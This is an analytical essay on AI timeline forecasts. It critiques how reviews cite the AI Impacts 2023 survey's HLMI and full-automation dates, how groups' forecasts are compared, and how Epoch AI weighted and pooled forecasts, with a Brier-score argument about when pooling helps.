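Sarma and colleagues' review pairs a result from AI Impacts' 2023 survey with a definition from a different survey. It cites the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour as an example of how wording affects answers, but describes the HLMI question as asking when machines can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13, as an earlier chapter of the review correctly notes. AI Impacts' definition covers *every task*, which the review's summary gets roughly right.

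Under Müller and Bostrom's definition, the gap no longer looks strange. A machine that matches a typical person in most professions may still be far from beating everyone in all of them, so a forecaster could reasonably put decades between the two. The questions actually asked leave little or no room for such a gap. The borrowed definition therefore weakens Sarma and colleagues' point.

Their summary also describes full automation of labour as requiring both capability and economic deployment, although AI Impacts told respondents to ignore adoption. This second error works in the same direction as the first.

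The borrowed wording also makes researchers look more cautious than they were. It suggests they did not expect machines to match typical workers in most professions until 2047. But that is an easier milestone than HLMI, so they may have expected it much earlier.

Sarma and colleagues checked every reference in the review, and this one is correct, since Grace and colleagues report the 69-year gap. But the definition quoted beside the figure contains a mistake. A checker would have to compare its wording with the original questionnaire, as well as confirm the number, to catch the mistake.

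### Which of the two 2023 dates people cite

A writer can quote the right date with the right definition and still give an incomplete account. Adamczewski's citation check covered 20 articles from the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the 2023 survey's preprint.

| What the article reported from the survey | Articles |
|---|---|
| HLMI date only | 6 |
| Both dates | 1 |
| FAOL date only | 0 |
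| Other results only (extinction risk, or two narrow tasks) | 2 |
| No figures | 11 |

If the six authors who gave one date had each chosen it by tossing a coin, all six would have picked HLMI only one time in 64. So the preference for HLMI is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. With seven articles, the 95% confidence interval for the share giving only HLMI runs from about 42% to over 99%. The sample also wasn't random, because the articles were in Google Scholar's order and all dated from 2024.

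A reader who was 30 at the time of the survey would be 54 in 2047 and 123 in 2116, so the HLMI date suggests a change during their working life and the FAOL date suggests one after their death.

80,000 Hours has a fair reason to emphasise the HLMI date. It discusses both results but lists only the HLMI date in its summary table, and argues that a forecast for "all tasks" is more relevant to when AI might speed up research. That reason doesn't justify calling 2047 the date when researchers expect human-level AI without mentioning the other result, 2116.

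### Five groups in one table

The same table in 80,000 Hours' review gives the year by which each of five groups saw a 25% chance of AGI. The years range from 2026 for the leaders of AI companies to 2047 for the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The table dates every forecast and lists each group's weaknesses, which is more than most comparisons include.

It also marks the superforecasters and Samotsvety as using Metaculus's definition, which isn't quite right. The superforecasters' tournament mixed criteria from Metaculus's two AGI questions. Samotsvety forecast a single test, in which a system must pass as human to judges who are trying to expose it, while competing with a person from the top 5% who can consult experts. That test is harder than passing as human in an ordinary conversation, but it doesn't require a robot to assemble a model car. Nobody can say in advance which definition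 a system would meet first.

Matching the dates fixes part of the comparison. In Hadshar's figures, the tournament superforecasters' 50% date for advanced AI is 2060, and the forecasts closed in October 2022. That is 29 years later than the Metaculus date of 2031 from December 2024. But on 11 October 2022 the Metaculus date was 2039, according to the research group Epoch AI, which makes the gap at that time 21 years. About eight of the 29 years therefore came from comparing forecasts made more than two years apart. The other 21 reflect the different definitions as well as any disagreement between the two groups.

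### Epoch AI's pooled curves

80,000 Hours puts "some weight on all the groups" without saying how much. Epoch AI's 2023 literature review of AI timelines used numerical weights. It divided ten forecasts into two sets of five, one from explicit models and one from people's overall judgement. Epoch asked eight staff members how much they trusted each forecast, scaled each person's weights to add up to 100%, and averaged them across staff. It then fitted a gamma curve to each forecast and combined the curves within each set.

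For the models, Epoch took a weighted average of the probabilities. The weight stands for the chance that a model's assumptions are essentially right:

P(AI by year t) = w₁ · P₁(t) + w₂ · P₂(t) + … + w₅ · P₅(t)

This works as a probability calculation only if exactly one of the five models is right. Suppose a staff member gave each model a 10% chance of being right, leaving a 50% chance that all five are wrong. Scaling the weights to total 100% would raise each to 20% and leave no chance that all five are wrong.

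The models disagree so widely that the weights largely determine the result. Half the weight went to Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates when developers could afford as much computation as nature needed to produce intelligence. It gives a 47% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2050. Another 28% of the weight went to Tom Davidson's model, which treats past AI research as a series of failed attempts and gives an 11% chance. The pooled curve gives 27% by 2050 and doesn't reach 50% until 2089. Applying individual staff members' weights to the published probabilities gives between about 16% and 41% for 2050.

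Epoch used the geometric mean of odds for the judgement-based set because it considered these to be people's overall forecasts, not competing sets of assumptions.

| Forecast | Event | Weight | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety (8 people) | A demanding Turing test | 40% | 60% |
| Metaculus (314 people) | Metaculus's AGI criteria | 23% | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra | Transformative AI | 17% | 60% |
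| Holden Karnofsky | Transformative AI | 12% | 44% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 (738 people) | HLMI | 8% | 40% |
| Pooled | – | 100% | 57% |

The pooled curve reaches 50% in 2045. The weights matter much less here, since individual staff members' weights would give between 54% and 59% for 2050. But the forecasts are not independent. Cotra based her personal forecast on her own model, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the other set.

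Epoch's weights count each Samotsvety forecaster as much as about 460 of the surveyed researchers. This could be reasonable, since the choice of forecasters mattered more than the formula in the 2011–2015 tournament. But the weights also affect how much each event counts. Suppose everyone agreed that there was a 70% chance of AI passing the Turing test by 2050 and a 30% chance of HLMI by then. Pooling just those two forecasts with Epoch's weights would give 64%. Giving Samotsvety more weight because its judgement is trusted therefore also moves the pooled figure towards the probability of the event as Samotsvety defined it.

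Epoch warns that the forecasts concern slightly different things and that the pooled dates should be taken with "an extra pinch of salt". It also published every weight, so readers can substitute their own.

### Is rough pooling better than picking one source?

Adamczewski defends pooling unlike questions by arguing that science always involves combining things that are alike in some ways and different in others. He thinks the separate results should also be available, but that a useful summary needs some aggregation. Relying on one source is also a choice of weights, with 100% for that source and zero for the rest.

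There is a mathematical argument for pooling as well. When several sources forecast the same event, the Brier score of their average probability is never worse than the average of their separate scores. Take two forecasts of 8% and 47%, whose average is 27.5%:

| | Average of the two scores | Score of the average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| The event doesn't happen | 0.23 | 0.15 |

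Whatever the outcome, a reader who pools the two sources can expect a better score than one who picks between them at random. Picking the more accurate source may do better still, but nobody has the scored forecasts needed to identify it for human-level AI.

This argument depends on the sources forecasting the same event, because otherwise they can't all be scored against one outcome. Suppose a system passed Samotsvety's Turing test in 2035, but machines couldn't do every task until 2060. A forecast of 2035 for the first event and a forecast of 2060 for the second would both be exactly right, and their average would be wrong for both events.

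Pooling is therefore a good default for sources that share a definition, such as several groups answering the same Metaculus question. When definitions differ, readers do better to start with the source that covers the event they care about and use the others as a check. For example, only one of Epoch's five judgement-based forecasts is about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and it has 8% of the weight.
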